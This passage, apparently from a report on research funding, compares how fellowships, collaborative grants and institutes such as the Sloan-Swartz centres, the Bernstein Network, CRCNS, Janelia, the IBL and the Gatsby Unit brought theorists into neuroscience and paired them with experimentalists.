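Abbott reports that by 2008 the programme had supported almost 80 researchers who moved from other fields into faculty posts in neuroscience. According to The Transmitter, it had funded more than 100 postdoctoral fellows at more than a dozen institutions by the time it closed. Dividing the first figure by the second would not give a reliable success rate, because the figures are 17 years apart, the second is only a lower limit, and Abbott's total may include people who never held a fellowship.

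More than 65 people attended the centres' 2003 summer meeting, including 14 former fellows whom the organizers had invited because they by then held regular academic posts (Swartz Foundation, 2003). According to the same report, almost all the theorists at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had come through the programme. Without the programme, the laboratory would probably have had different theorists, but it might still have had some.

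These figures don't measure how many fellows would have become neuroscientists anyway. Hopfield, Bialek and Abbott had all moved into neuroscience before the first centre opened. The centres were at leading institutions and could pick strong applicants, and the field was growing and needed staff. Estimating the programme's effect would require following applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship, or comparing the five original institutions with similar ones that had no centre. Nobody seems to have published such a study or any other formal evaluation.

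Participants in the NINDS workshop generally agreed that the centres had succeeded and deserved copying on a larger scale. But some of them had a stake in the programme as well as knowing it well. Of the 14 participants from outside the NIH, four worked at institutions with a Sloan centre, including Marder, a co-chair, and Bialek had been a visitor at the San Francisco centre.

The accounts of how the fellowships worked are better evidence than the totals. Miller and Kennedy identify a specific obstacle, the cost to a laboratory of hiring someone who still has to learn the subject. An independent salary removes that obstacle, but no one knows how many careers depended on this.

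### Germany's Bernstein Network

The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research started a larger programme in 2004, named after the nineteenth-century physiologist Julius Bernstein. CORDIS's *Germany launches brain research network* reported at the time that the ministry was setting up Bernstein Centers in Berlin, Freiburg, Göttingen and Munich, with €34 million for the first five years. That is about €1.7 million per centre per year, more than three times what a Sloan centre had received a decade earlier. Freiburg received €8 million, according to the University of Freiburg's *Das Denken verstehen* (2004).

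The ministry wanted its funding to produce more than theorists. The partners included hospitals and companies, and the plans included treatments for brain diseases, better computers, new teaching methods and spin-off firms. According to the Bernstein Network's *History*, experimental and theoretical groups in the network always worked together.

Germany also funded scientists after their fellowships, the stage at which many American theorists struggled to advance. Pyle (2000), who gave a second account of the NINDS workshop in *Computational and Theoretical Neuroscience*, says that theorists found few faculty posts in biology departments. Young scientists of any nationality could compete for Germany's Bernstein Award, worth up to €1.25 million over five years, to start an independent research group at a German institution. Huber Brösamle (2013), who ran the network's coordination office,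 announced the ninth round of the competition.

Universities also created permanent jobs. The Berlin centre has five Bernstein professorships. According to the German science news service idw, 80 people had completed doctorates there since 2008 and 76 had earned master's degrees. Freiburg raised almost €20 million in outside funding for computational neuroscience and neurotechnology. According to CORDIS's *A new hub for the neurosciences*, this money made several new professorships possible.

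These posts helped the network continue after the ministry's funding ended. Many centres and research groups then became permanent parts of their universities. Since 2016 the network has been a kind of scientific society, and it now has more than 200 research groups and 600 individual scientists from around the world.

Berlin's centre also had a formal review, which the American programme seems never to have had. Five reviewers assessed its achievements, and Humboldt University then extended its part of the centre for five years, according to the Bernstein Network's *Bernstein Center Berlin on its way to becoming a permanent institution*. The review could help the university decide whether the centre was good enough to keep, but it did not compare the centre's achievements with what the same money might have achieved elsewhere.

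### Government training grants in the United States

The American government funded newcomers mostly through training grants. The main type at the NIH, the T32, goes to a university, which chooses the students or postdoctoral researchers and pays them from the grant. Like a Sloan fellow, a trainee therefore doesn't depend on one laboratory's project money.

Columbia has two training grants relevant to theory. In 2025 Abbott and the experimentalist Rudy Behnia won a renewal for its graduate programme in theoretical neuroscience. In the same months three of their colleagues won a new grant to train postdoctoral researchers in both computational and experimental work on how the brain controls movement. Zhuravleva and Uhimov (2025) report both awards in the newsletter *ZI Friday Funding Monthly Digest*.

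The National Science Foundation's IGERT programme, which began in the late 1990s, also supported doctoral training across disciplines, including some in computational neuroscience. The NIH Blueprint for Neuroscience Research, which several NIH institutes started together in 2004, paid for training programmes in computational neuroscience.

Government money often comes with limits on nationality. The NIH's standard individual fellowship for postdoctoral researchers is open only to US citizens and permanent residents. People from any country could hold a Sloan or Swartz fellowship, which Marder says "created an international field".

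### Converting physicists or teaching biologists mathematics

Participants in the NINDS workshop disagreed about whether to keep retraining physical scientists in neuroscience, as the Sloan centres did, or to teach mathematics to biologists, perhaps from the start of their undergraduate degrees. In its account of the meeting, NINDS calls both strategies essential, whereas Pyle reports a suggestion that teaching biologists might be the more important goal.

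The advantage of conversion is that the candidates have already spent years acquiring the hardest technical skills. They are also needed as teachers, since biology students cannot learn theory in a department where no one knows it. But in 2000, postdoctoral researchers in physics earned much more than those in biology, and learning a second field could take many years. Even those who accepted the pay cut struggled to win NIH grants, because they had not learned to write applications that biologists would approve.

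The argument for teaching mathematics to biologists is that there are far more of them, and that a biologist who learns it just before becoming a professor will pass it on to every later student. The obstacle was the undergraduate curriculum, which universities had designed for future doctors and filled with material to memorize. Participants did not agree that biology students should have to take a course such as nonlinear dynamics. They expected students to choose mathematics once they saw the need for it, as many had already done with computing.

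Charles Wilson, an editor of the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience*, said that the number of papers was growing much faster than the arrival of outsiders could explain, which meant that many biologists must have been teaching themselves. This was one editor's impression, but Abbott noticed a similar change among students. By 2008, he wrote, many in the life sciences had a solid grasp of basic mathematics and programming, and those who didn't "at least feel guilty about it". Summer courses helped both groups. Jim Bower and Koch set up the first at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and others have copied it around the world.

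The two strategies are not really substitutes, because a converted physicist usually becomes a theorist, while most biologists who learn some mathematics remain experimentalists. With this training, they can judge a model, collaborate with the person who built it and design an experiment to test it. Marder wants one person to have both the intuition of a very good biologist and the tools of a well-trained physicist. It is impossible to tell from the outcome figures which route produces more such people, because the figures come from programmes for converts and graduate students, and nobody seems to have counted the biologists who learned theory.

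The workshop also considered a hybrid scheme that would have paid for a few years of postdoctoral research in a new field and then for a faculty post in a department that wanted to broaden its work. This would have addressed the shortages of both training and jobs. Another proposal was to give professors paid leave to learn a new subject or design new courses, since few could do so on top of research, teaching and administration.

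### Conferences

Newcomers also needed somewhere to present work that most biologists found too mathematical and most physicists found too biological. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an electrical engineer at Caltech, organized an early workshop that led in 1987 to the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, or NIPS. Bialek and colleagues presented their method for reading motion from a fly's neuron there in 1989. The conference, now called NeurIPS, has since become the largest in AI.

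Other meetings focused on the brain. The annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting was already running when the first Sloan centres opened, as the OCNS's *CNS 1994 Abstracts* (1994) show. Cosyne, short for Computational and Systems Neuroscience, began in 2004. In 2005 the Bernstein Network started a symposium that grew into an international conference.

The Sloan-Swartz centres had met every summer since 1995, on a much smaller scale. Each centre sent a group to present unfinished work over about four days, with ample time for discussion. Xiao-Jing Wang of New York University recalls arguments at these meetings about the nature of working memory. Swartz sat in the front row with index cards, some already filled with questions.

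Sloan also paid for single meetings. In 1999 it gave $30,000 for a conference on persistent neural activity to Seung, who had proposed the line attractor for eye position three years earlier. It gave Caltech the same amount for a workshop on theories of and experiments on gain fields, in which one signal, such as eye position, scales a neuron's response to another signal.

The German and American networks also exchanged visitors, and ten Bernstein fellows attended the Sloan-Swartz meeting in 2008. In SciLogs' *An exchange part 1*, a Bernstein doctoral student describes a later visit, to a meeting in Seattle. The student used experiments and models to study how walking flies respond to flickering light. At dinner on the last evening, the student and a neighbour realized that the flies' behaviour was related to an effect with an unknown mechanism that other researchers had recently studied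 in people. This is only one anecdote, and the student doesn't say whether anything came of it, but the organizers hoped for this sort of contact.

### The end of the Swartz fellowships

The Swartz Foundation also rewarded established theorists. In 2008 it gave its first $25,000 prize for theoretical and computational neuroscience to Wilfrid Rall, who had once struggled to publish his work on dendrites. Abbott, Sejnowski and Sompolinsky, who had all directed Swartz centres, shared the 2024 Brain Prize, a major award from Denmark's Lundbeck Foundation.

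By then the foundation was running out of money. Its tax filings show negative annual income since 2012 and steadily shrinking assets. In 2025 it told a grantee that it was ending the programme because of "financial constraints". The American fellowships still depended on a single donor. The Bernstein centres had also lost their original funding, but German universities had taken over many of their posts.

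The closure came during deep cuts to American science funding. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory regrets the closure but thinks the programme had largely met its original goals. He thinks so partly because he now rarely hears people say that theorists are out of touch with data. Miller says that only a handful of places did computational neuroscience when the centres began, and that probably every major research university now has a professor with the skills to do it.

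A physicist who wants to change fields can find more teachers now than in 1994, but still needs funding while learning the biology. The current Shanahan Fellowship, at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington in Seattle, follows much the same plan as Stevens's. It lasts three years, is meant for people from varied technical backgrounds and gives each fellow a mentor at both institutions. Salaries start at $106,780, according to Shea-Brown (2025), in *Shanahan Fellowship at Allen Institute / UW*, so fellows avoid the low pay that worried participants in the NINDS workshop. The directors are Koch, Caltech's first hire in 1986, and Adrienne Fairhall, who had studied adaptation in the fly's visual system.

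## Grants that required theorists and experimentalists to work together

A Swartz fellow could spend years in an experimental laboratory without building a model that anyone there tested. In 2002 two American agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIH, began a joint programme called Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS), which funds a research project only if people with different expertise carry it out together.

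### The rule in 2004 and in 2024

The first call for proposals, released in November 2001, drew what the National Science Foundation (NSF) described as an overwhelming response. The NSF's *Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS)* gives the rules for the second call, which covered the competitions of 2004 to 2006. The agencies based the program on the belief that scientists are often more productive and creative when they work with people trained in other fields. They presented this as already recognized and cited no study for it.

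Applicants had to show that their collaboration was interdisciplinary, for instance by naming a co-investigator with qualifications and a post in a different field. The agencies cited a computer scientist and a neurobiologist as a typical pair. They warned that they might return a proposal without review if it was not clearly "innovative, collaborative, and interdisciplinary in nature".

They also expected modellers and neuroscientists to develop and refine a model together, possibly over a long period, and then use it to help design experiments and form new hypotheses. A group that only fitted a model to finished data would not have met this expectation, even if it satisfied the rule about who had to take part.

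The National Science Foundation's 2008 call kept the requirement. It replaced the 2004 statement that the research would "optimally" produce hypotheses biologists could test with one that it "should" do so. The agencies now expected theorists on the team as well as modellers and experimentalists, and asked for a two-page plan for coordinating the work. The passage setting out the requirement no longer included the warning about returning proposals.

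By 2024 the agencies no longer specified which disciplines the partners should come from. The National Science Foundation's call for that year still requires at least two investigators to collaborate, but applicants decide what expertise the problem needs and have to convince the reviewers that they have it. Reviewers judge the "quality and value of collaboration" as a separate criterion. They consider whether the partners' skills complement each other, whether each person's role is clear and whether the project brings together people who have not worked together before. The coordination plan must identify the budget items that pay for joint work, such as meetings or student exchanges.

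The change probably reflects the field's growth. A rule about qualifications and posts is easy to check, but it made more sense when most theorists worked in physics or computer science departments. Once neuroscience departments had hired theorists, a theorist and an experimentalist from the same department could look less interdisciplinary on paper than a biologist and a computer scientist who only processed the biologist's data. The 2024 criterion is closer to what matters, but it depends more on the reviewers' judgement. It also doesn't guarantee that a theorist takes part. The programme covers data analysis as well as theory, so an expert in recording and an expert in statistical software could qualify.

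### Budgets, partner countries and an uncertain future

In 2004 the agencies expected to spend about $5 million a year on 15 to 20 awards. Each would last three to five years and cost $100,000 to $500,000 a year, with most near the lower end. In 2024 they expected to make 20 to 30 awards a year and promised at least $5 million, with $20 million to $30 million possible if the proposals were good enough and the money was available.

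Individual awards have not grown in the same way. The NIH capped its awards at $250,000 a year in direct costs in 2004 and has kept that cap, although American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2024. Two laboratories that split the maximum equally get $125,000 each a year.

Until at least 2008, the NSF and NIH were the only funders. By 2024 the US Department of Energy had joined, along with agencies in Germany, France, Israel, Japan and Spain. The German partner was the ministry that had founded the Bernstein Network. International partners describe their work as a single project, a joint panel reviews it, and each country's agency pays its own researchers. Applicants must also plan exchanges of students and researchers.

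The last deadline under the 2024 call was 12 November 2025. The next day, grant holders gathered at UC San Diego for the programme's annual meeting, which Sejnowski helped organize. The National Science Foundation has since listed CRCNS as waiting for a new call, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The programme's coordinator works in the NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) reports that the agency's proposed budget would close this directorate and move some of its grants elsewhere. In August 2026 the NSF announced $1.5 billion in new funding opportunities, none of them from this directorate. CRCNS could continue without it, because four other NSF directorates, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy also took part in the 2024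 call. The NIH's *Computational Approaches in Fundamental Neuroscience* (2026) is not a funding call, but it encourages researchers to propose multidisciplinary work of this kind through the agency's general grants.

### Simons and the BRAIN Initiative

Other funders wrote different rules about who had to be on the team.

| Programme | Who had to take part | Money | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRCNS, 2004 | Modellers and neuroscientists, with proof of an interdisciplinary collaboration | About $5 million a year for 15–20 awards | 3–5 years |
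| CRCNS, 2024 | At least two investigators with complementary expertise | $5 million to $30 million a year for 20–30 awards | 3–5 years |
| Simons Global Brain pilot awards, 2021 | Individuals could apply | $400,000 per investigator in total | 2 years |
| BRAIN theory award, 2025 | Future users of the theory or method, to give feedback | $6 million a year for up to 15 awards | 3 years |
| BRAIN team award, 2026 | Three to six lead investigators, combining experiment and computation | Up to $8 million a year for up to 5 awards | Up to 5 years |

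The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science and mathematics based in New York, launched the Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain in July 2014. According to its announcement, *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain* (2014), neuroscientists had mostly studied how the brain detects stimuli and produces movements, and the foundation wanted to understand the decisions, motivations and thoughts in between. Research on these processes needs theory more, because experimenters cannot control the input to the neurons involved as they can for neurons near the eye or ear.

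The foundation asked for simultaneous recordings from many single neurons, together with advanced analysis and modelling. Monash University's *Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain 2014 Research Award* (2014) reproduces the call, which required a current or future collaboration between experimentalists and theorists, "within or between labs". So an experimental laboratory that already employed a theorist could meet this requirement. University of Utah Health's *2021 Collaboration on the Global Brain Pilot Awards* (2021) describes later pilot awards, which went to individuals with bold ideas.

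Many of the funded projects were partnerships. The Simons Foundation's list of projects, *Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain*, includes a study by the experimentalist Marlene Cohen and the theorist Brent Doiron of how attention changes the variability of neurons. According to their title, this change "constrains circuit models", so the data were meant to guide the theory. Two theorists at Columbia, Liam Paninski and Stefano Fusi, each appear in two of the first five projects. Theorists can join several projects because they don't have to run the experiments, but each project then gets only part of their attention. The foundation still funds neuroscience through collaborations, and in November 2026 it announced one on how energy shapes the brain's computations (Simons Foundation, 2026).

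The BRAIN Initiative, a US government programme that began in 2014 to develop new tools for studying the brain, at first made collaboration optional. In an early call, the National Institutes of Health encouraged neurobiologists to work with physicists, mathematicians, statisticians and engineers. A separate call in 2015 was for new theories, models and statistical methods for making sense of complex data, according to the Simons Foundation's *BRAIN Initiative Funding Opportunity* (2015).

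The current version of the theory award is almost the reverse of CRCNS. Under the National Institutes of Health's *Theories, Models and Methods for Analysis of Complex Data from the Brain*, grant holders may do experiments only to estimate a model's parameters or to test the theory or method they are developing. The agency rejects proposals for other experiments before review, which presumably stops laboratories from using theory money for routine data collection. Each project needs a group of future users to give feedback, instead of an experimental partner. This makes it less likely that a method will go unused, but a user who tries finished software has much less influence on a theory than a partner who helped choose the question.

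The BRAIN Initiative asks for much closer collaboration from the teams it funds. Its large awards run for five years and can be renewed once. Applicants should base the design of their experiments on theory or models and should deliver models that make predictions. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH reissues notice of funding opportunity for Exploratory Team-Research BRAIN Circuit Programs* set out the terms of a smaller award for teams with three to six leaders. In August 2026, the NIH replaced that award with a team award that has much more detailed rules.

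### What a theorist can add before the experiment

Requiring theorists and experimentalists to apply together should help most when the theory affects which experiment to do. One such experiment was a 2020 study of dopamine by HyungGoo Kim and colleagues, which The Transmitter's *Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists* describes as designed to distinguish two theories.

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release. As a mouse approaches a reward, the activity of these neurons often rises steadily. According to one theory, they signal value, meaning how much reward the animal expects from its current position. According to the other, they signal a prediction error:

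δ = r + γ V(next position) − V(current position)

Here V is the value of a position, r is any reward the animal receives at that moment, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose six positions on a track have values of 10, 12, 15, 19, 24 and 30, with no reward until the end and γ close enough to 1 to ignore. A value signal rises from 10 to 30 as the mouse runs. An error signal, which is the difference between neighbouring values, also rises, from 2 to 6. Researchers therefore could not easily tell the theories apart from recordings of ordinary runs, however many they made.

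Kim and colleagues used virtual reality to move a mouse instantly to another part of the track. In the example, a jump from the second position to the fifth raises the value signal from 12 to 24, and it stays high. The error signal instead has a brief burst of 12, then drops to 6 as the mouse runs on. The neurons behaved as the error theory predicted.

If the theorists had joined after the recordings were made, they would have had only ordinary runs to interpret. The essay in The Transmitter, by one of the study's co-authors, does not credit a particular grant for the work. The study therefore illustrates what the CRCNS rules were meant to achieve, but it is not evidence that the rules worked.

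### The token theorist

The same essay accuses some experimentalists of adding theorists to their grant proposals "to add flavor" and treating them as an afterthought once the experiments begin. The author writes from experience and gives no figures, so it is unclear how common the practice is. It would be easy to explain, since adding a name to a proposal takes little effort and may decide whether the project gets funded. After the award, the experimentalist controls the animals, the equipment and the data, and can finish the planned experiments without the theorist. A theorist could equally add an experimentalist for appearance and then work only with old data.

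Some experimentalists may also not know what to ask a theorist. In 2023 the essay's author taught a course for graduate students in experimental neuroscience, who each brought a current research project. The plan was to apply models to these projects, but many students thought "computation" meant running software on their data. The author gave up on finished models and asked only for a clear theoretical question. Working out these questions took up most of the course, and afterwards the students returned to much the same work.

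The author still recommends more grants for joint work and names CRCNS and the Simons collaboration as models. The Simons Foundation owns The Transmitter, so the outlet is not a neutral judge of the Simons collaboration. But the author complains about token theorists, and so has little reason to recommend programmes that mainly produce them.

The 2026 team award addresses the problem more directly than any of the earlier calls. The National Institutes of Health's *Integrative Team-Research BRAIN Circuits Program* has several rules that continue to apply after the team has won the money:

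- The project may have only one aim, because separate aims let each laboratory work alone.
- Each lead investigator should normally spend at least 20% of their time on it, so nobody can lead more than five such projects.
- Young researchers must have mentors in more than one laboratory.
- The team must explain how it will share credit, and no single person may dominate decisions about priorities or money.
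- A manager must spend at least half of their time on the project, and the team reports to the NIH each year against a timetable that includes meetings between experimenters and modellers.

The NIH withdraws an application that does not integrate experiment and computation. Joint mentoring may be the most useful of these rules, because a student who works in both laboratories has to understand both. Two students first brought Abbott and Marder together. The drawbacks of the rules are that applicants must fill several pages with management plans and that half of a manager's salary comes out of the research budget.

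The first deadline worked against the aim of forming new teams. The NIH published the call on 31 August 2026 and gave applicants 38 days, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The agency told them to consult its staff at least eight weeks before the deadline, which was impossible. Existing teams could still apply, but everyone else had about five weeks to find partners and agree on a single question. Rushing makes token partners more likely. The next deadlines, in June 2027 and June 2028, leave much more time.

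### Does the requirement work?

The funders' calls for proposals set out rules and budgets but don't report results. CRCNS has lasted more than 20 years and attracted partners in five countries, so several governments evidently thought it worth funding. That is weak evidence that requiring theorists and experimentalists to work together improved the science. Marmarelis and Naka, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, and Abbott and Marder all formed productive partnerships before the programme existed. If CRCNS mostly chose pairs like these, it may have funded good research without causing any new collaboration.

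An evaluator could find out whether theory influenced the experiments in CRCNS projects by comparing the experiments each team proposed with those it did, and checking whether a model prompted any changes. The NSF and NIH already hold much of the material needed, since grant holders must file annual and final reports. Publications would be fairly easy to count, because both agencies list the projects in public databases, but a count wouldn't distinguish theorists whose work influenced the experiment from those who only analyzed the results at the end.

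## Theorists inside experimental institutes and in separate theory groups

Some institutions hire embedded theorists, who work inside a laboratory or institute devoted mainly to experiments. Others set up standalone theory groups, which consist mainly of theorists and have their own leadership and budget. The arrangement matters partly because it affects which problems theorists take up. In his Nobel lecture, *Physics is a point of view*, Hopfield (2025) calls the choice of problems the main thing that determines what a scientist accomplishes.

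### Bell Laboratories

In the early 1980s, Hopfield persuaded Bell Laboratories, part of the telephone company AT&T, to hire neuroscientists. Kleinfeld recalls that in 1981 Hopfield convinced Arno Penzias, one of the laboratories' leaders, that neuroscience could improve computing and algorithms. Hopfield also argued that theory would not get far without a strong experimental programme beside it. He had seen such a partnership work in physics, where he shared a prize in 1969 with David Thomas, a Bell Laboratories experimentalist.

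John Connor and Alan Gelperin arrived in 1982, and David Tank a year later. Tank did both theory and experiments. He and Hopfield applied networks of graded neurons to optimization problems, and he ran the Biological Computation Research department from 1991 to 2001, according to Nokia's *Neurophysics research*.

The experimental programme mattered most for its instruments. A neuron takes in calcium when it spikes, so a dye that responds to calcium can reveal which cells are active. In 1986 Connor published the first digital images of calcium changing across neurons, using cells grown in culture. He used dyes that the chemist Roger Tsien had just developed and a light-sensitive chip of a type invented at Bell Laboratories. Two years later he and Tank, with Rodolfo Llinás of New York University, imaged calcium changes in neurons in slices of cerebellum.

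Living brains were much harder to image because tissue scatters light. Winfried Denk, who joined in 1993, had helped invent a solution, the two-photon microscope, as a student at Cornell University. In this microscope, a dye molecule glows only if it absorbs two photons at almost the same moment, so halving the light's intensity cuts the glow to a quarter. Where the laser beam is ten times as wide as at its focus, the light is a hundred times weaker but hits a hundred times as many molecules. A layer of tissue there would glow as brightly as the focus with ordinary fluorescence, but only a hundredth as brightly with two-photon excitation. Nearly all the light therefore comes from the focus, and the microscope can count it even if it scatters on the way out.

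In 1997 Denk, Tank, Kleinfeld and Karel Svoboda reported calcium signals from single neurons in the cortex of living rats. Jing Wang, a former fellow of Gelperin's, then helped bring the method to flies at Columbia University. By 2003 the Columbia group had combined it with a calcium-sensitive protein made by the fly's own cells. Seelig and Jayaraman used the same combination in 2015 to watch the bump of activity move around the fly's compass.

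Kleinfeld credits Hopfield with catalysing this chain, but Kleinfeld took part in it, so he is not neutral. The chain is better evidence for funding experiments alongside theory than for any way of managing theorists. Connor and Denk did not get their designs from attractor theory, and the microscope came from Cornell. But the fly experiments depended on these instruments, which a theory group alone would not have developed.

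### Theorists at Janelia

Jayaraman's laboratory is at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, which belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organization. Svoboda also moved there. Theorists at Janelia lead their own groups, but most of their neighbours do experiments. Janelia's *Computation and Theory Labs* describes their work as helping to decide which experiments to do first and extracting understanding from the data.

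One of these theorists, Shaul Druckmann, worked on short-term memory. Recordings had shown that neurons' activity constantly changed while an animal held something in mind, though researchers had expected it to stay steady. Druckmann found that a simple network could keep a memory constant while its neurons' activity shifted. For example, if a memory is stored as the sum of two neurons' firing rates, the rates can go from 8 and 2 to 5 and 5, then to 1 and 9, without changing the memory.

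Svoboda's group was meanwhile training mice to find a pole with their whiskers, wait a few seconds for a beep, and then move left or right depending on where the pole had been. When the researchers used light to silence one area at the front of the cortex, the mice did much worse. Arnold (2015) reports in *Navigating the Torrent* that Druckmann began revising his models to fit these data. Druckmann, an embedded theorist, also co-authored the 2017 paper in which Kim and Jayaraman imposed a new direction on the fly's compass. That experiment was one of the most decisive tests of an attractor theory.

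Jeremy Freeman, another group leader, worked even closer to the experiments. He and a member of Svoboda's laboratory analysed recordings while a mouse was still running through a virtual environment, so that they could use the results to choose what to do next. He told Kresge (2015), in *The Theory Connection*, that he could meet all his collaborators by sitting at Janelia's coffee bar for a day.

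But much of what Janelia's computational researchers produced was software for analysing data, rather than theories of how the brain produces behaviour. Kristin Branson built a program that learns to recognize behaviours such as chasing or turning in videos of flies, and used it to screen 2,000 genetic lines of flies. Freeman built a library for analysing recordings too large for one computer, and estimated that 10 to 20 laboratories were using it. Experimentalists needed these tools because an hour of imaging a zebrafish's brain could produce more than a terabyte of data.

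### The International Brain Laboratory

The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) embeds theorists in a collaboration between laboratories rather than in a single building. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) sets out the plan of its founders, 21 laboratories in Europe and the United States. They would all study the same decision-making task in mice, record from across the whole brain and build a theory of how it makes the decision. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the Simons Foundation gave about $14 million to start the project. Michael Häusser, one of the founders, told Physics Today in *Neuroscientists network to study the whole brain* (2018) that close work between theorists and experimentalists had until then been "rare and haphazard".

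About half the teams were theorists, and they took part in choosing the task. The Simons Foundation's *Building a New Model for Neuroscience Research* (2022) describes heated arguments over the choice. The theorists wanted a complex task that would give them more to analyse, while the experimentalists wanted a simple one because they would have to teach it to mice in a dozen laboratories. They settled on a task in which a mouse turns a wheel to report whether a striped pattern is on its left or right. The pattern is sometimes faint, and for stretches of trials it appears more often on one side.

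This lets theorists separate what the mouse sees from what it expects. Suppose the pattern appears on the left 80% of the time, so the odds favour left 4 to 1 before the mouse looks. If a faint pattern on its own favours right 2 to 1, the combined odds still favour left 2 to 1, and the mouse should choose left. A clear pattern on the right should overrule the expectation. Jonathan Pillow, one of the theorists, thought the final task was more interesting than the one first chosen. The experimentalists were also right to be cautious, because the first laboratories to try the task got very different results. The collaboration spent six months standardizing about 50 factors, such as the animals' food, before the data agreed.

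The IBL makes decisions by consent, so a proposal passes unless a member objects that it would harm the collaboration. All members get full access to data as soon as a laboratory uploads them. The founders planned for theorists to spend time in experimental laboratories. Häusser says theory is usually "tacked on to the project", whereas the IBL involved theorists before anyone had collected data.

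The collaboration recorded from about 300,000 neurons and published its map of the mouse brain in September 2025. Champalimaud Foundation (2025) reports that signals related to the decision appeared across almost the whole brain instead of passing through a series of specialized regions. The finding is substantial, but it is not yet the unified theory that the founders set out to build. Giving theorists half the places and an early say made the experiment more useful to them, but could not guarantee a theory.

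### The Gatsby Unit and the Redwood Center

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit opened at University College London in 1998 with £10 million over ten years from a foundation set up by David Sainsbury, then Britain's science minister. Times Higher Education reported that the unit would do "highly theoretical research". Geoffrey Hinton was its first head, and the first recruits included Peter Dayan, who later co-wrote the textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience*.

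Although the unit was separate, Times Higher Education's *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* reported before it opened that it would provide theoretical support to UCL's experimental groups. Its funder pays for researchers, support staff and overheads together, and reviews the unit about every five years. According to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuroscience*, this long-term approach lets researchers take on riskier work than a series of short projects would.

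In 2015 the unit moved into the building of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a new institute for experiments on brain circuits. The unit is in the middle of the building, connected to the experimental laboratories, according to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*. The unit and the centre now share a group leader, Andrew Saxe, and run a joint doctoral programme for students who want to combine theory with experiments.

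The Redwood Center began further from any laboratory. Jeff Hawkins, founder of the handheld computer company Palm, set it up in 2002 as a private non-profit institute in Menlo Park, California, to develop theories of the cerebral cortex. Fritz Sommer, who worked there, remembers being able to "think and discuss around the clock", with talks that ran from two in the afternoon until seven. In July 2005 the institute became part of the University of California, Berkeley, as a gift. Its director is Bruno Olshausen, who had earlier derived the oriented, striped receptive fields of neurons in visual cortex from photographs. *The Redwood Center gets its twentieth ring* (Bannai and Chuang, 2025) describes the center's history and current work.

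Some of the centre's work starts from a principle. Chris Kymn, for instance, asked what a brain area would need to represent new places efficiently by recombining familiar features. The resulting model accounts for place cells and grid cells and suggests connections between them that experimentalists could look for.

Other work there starts from data. Kailin Zhuang, who studies how the brain produces speech, needs to reduce recordings from many neurons to a few important patterns. The standard method, principal component analysis, keeps the patterns that vary most, which may be mostly noise. Zhuang uses a method that finds the patterns whose past gives the most information about their future. If one signal jumps at random between −10 and 10 while another drifts slowly between −1 and 1, the standard method picks the jumping signal and Zhuang's picks the drifting one. So a theorist in a standalone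 group can also become a data analyst, though Zhuang's method draws on information theory.

### Columbia's theory centre

Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience combines the two arrangements, as a theory group inside a mostly experimental institute. Abbott and Ken Miller founded it in 2005 after talks with three of Columbia's leading experimentalists, Richard Axel, Eric Kandel and Tom Jessell. Abbott told the Zuckerman Institute (2024) that the university planned to build up systems neuroscience, the study of how groups of neurons work together, which was what he and Miller would need.

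The experimentalists were taking a risk. Columbia Magazine's *20 Years of Modeling the Brain* says that at first even Kandel and Axel, both Nobel laureates, did not really understand what the newcomers did. After about a month, Kandel came to Abbott's office and said he had worked it out: "You create ideas."

Miller recalls in the Zuckerman Institute's *How Mathematicians and Physicists are Empowering Brain Science* that having two theorists in one place was unusual at the time. The centre now has nine principal investigators and about 80 people in all, who work on problems together instead of keeping to separate laboratories. Nathaniel Sawtell, an experimentalist at the institute, says he can bring them "my confusing data and my puzzles", which gives him the courage to try experiments whose results he may not understand.

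One of Sawtell's puzzles concerned a fish that navigates by sending out weak electric pulses. These pulses interfere with a second, passive sense that detects the electric fields of prey. The brain cancels the interference with a "negative image" of the pulse, but researchers did not know how it got the timing right. By combining recordings with models, Sawtell, Abbott and Ann Kennedy found that certain neurons send out delayed copies of the command that triggers the pulse, and that the brain uses these copies to cancel the interference. In *Learning How Little We Know About the Brain*, Gorman (2014) quotes the experimentalist Cori Bargmann, who credits Abbott with accepting "the messiness of real neuroscience data" and leading a generation of theorists to do the same.

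### Problems, data, credit and jobs

| | Who chooses the problem | When theorists see new data | Who employs theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia | Theorists, often with a neighbouring laboratory | Sometimes during the experiment | An institute made up mostly of experimentalists |
| IBL | All members, by consent | As soon as a laboratory uploads them | The member laboratories |
| Gatsby Unit | Theorists | When a collaborator shares or publishes them | A theory unit within a university |
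| Redwood Center | Theorists | When a collaborator shares or publishes them | A university |
| Columbia | Theorists, often starting from a colleague's puzzle | When a colleague brings them | A university, initially on the advice of experimentalists |

Credit is simplest to assign in a standalone group, where a theorist can publish a model alone, but it is a serious problem in a large collaboration. The IBL lists itself as first author of its main papers and includes a table in each showing who did what. It also gives young researchers their own projects, on which they can be first author. Simons Foundation's *The Science of Team Science* (2026) quotes Hannah Bayer, the IBL's former director, as saying that first-author papers are still "non-negotiable" for many people on the job market. A young theorist who spends years improving other people's experiments therefore takes a bigger career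 risk than one who publishes untested models.

Promotion is also difficult, because experimentalists may not be able to judge a theorist's work. Kandel's initial confusion did Abbott and Miller no harm, since Columbia had already hired them and both were well known. A young theorist whom nobody else in the department understands is in a weaker position. In a group like the Gatsby Unit, other theorists can judge the work, although they may share its author's blind spots.

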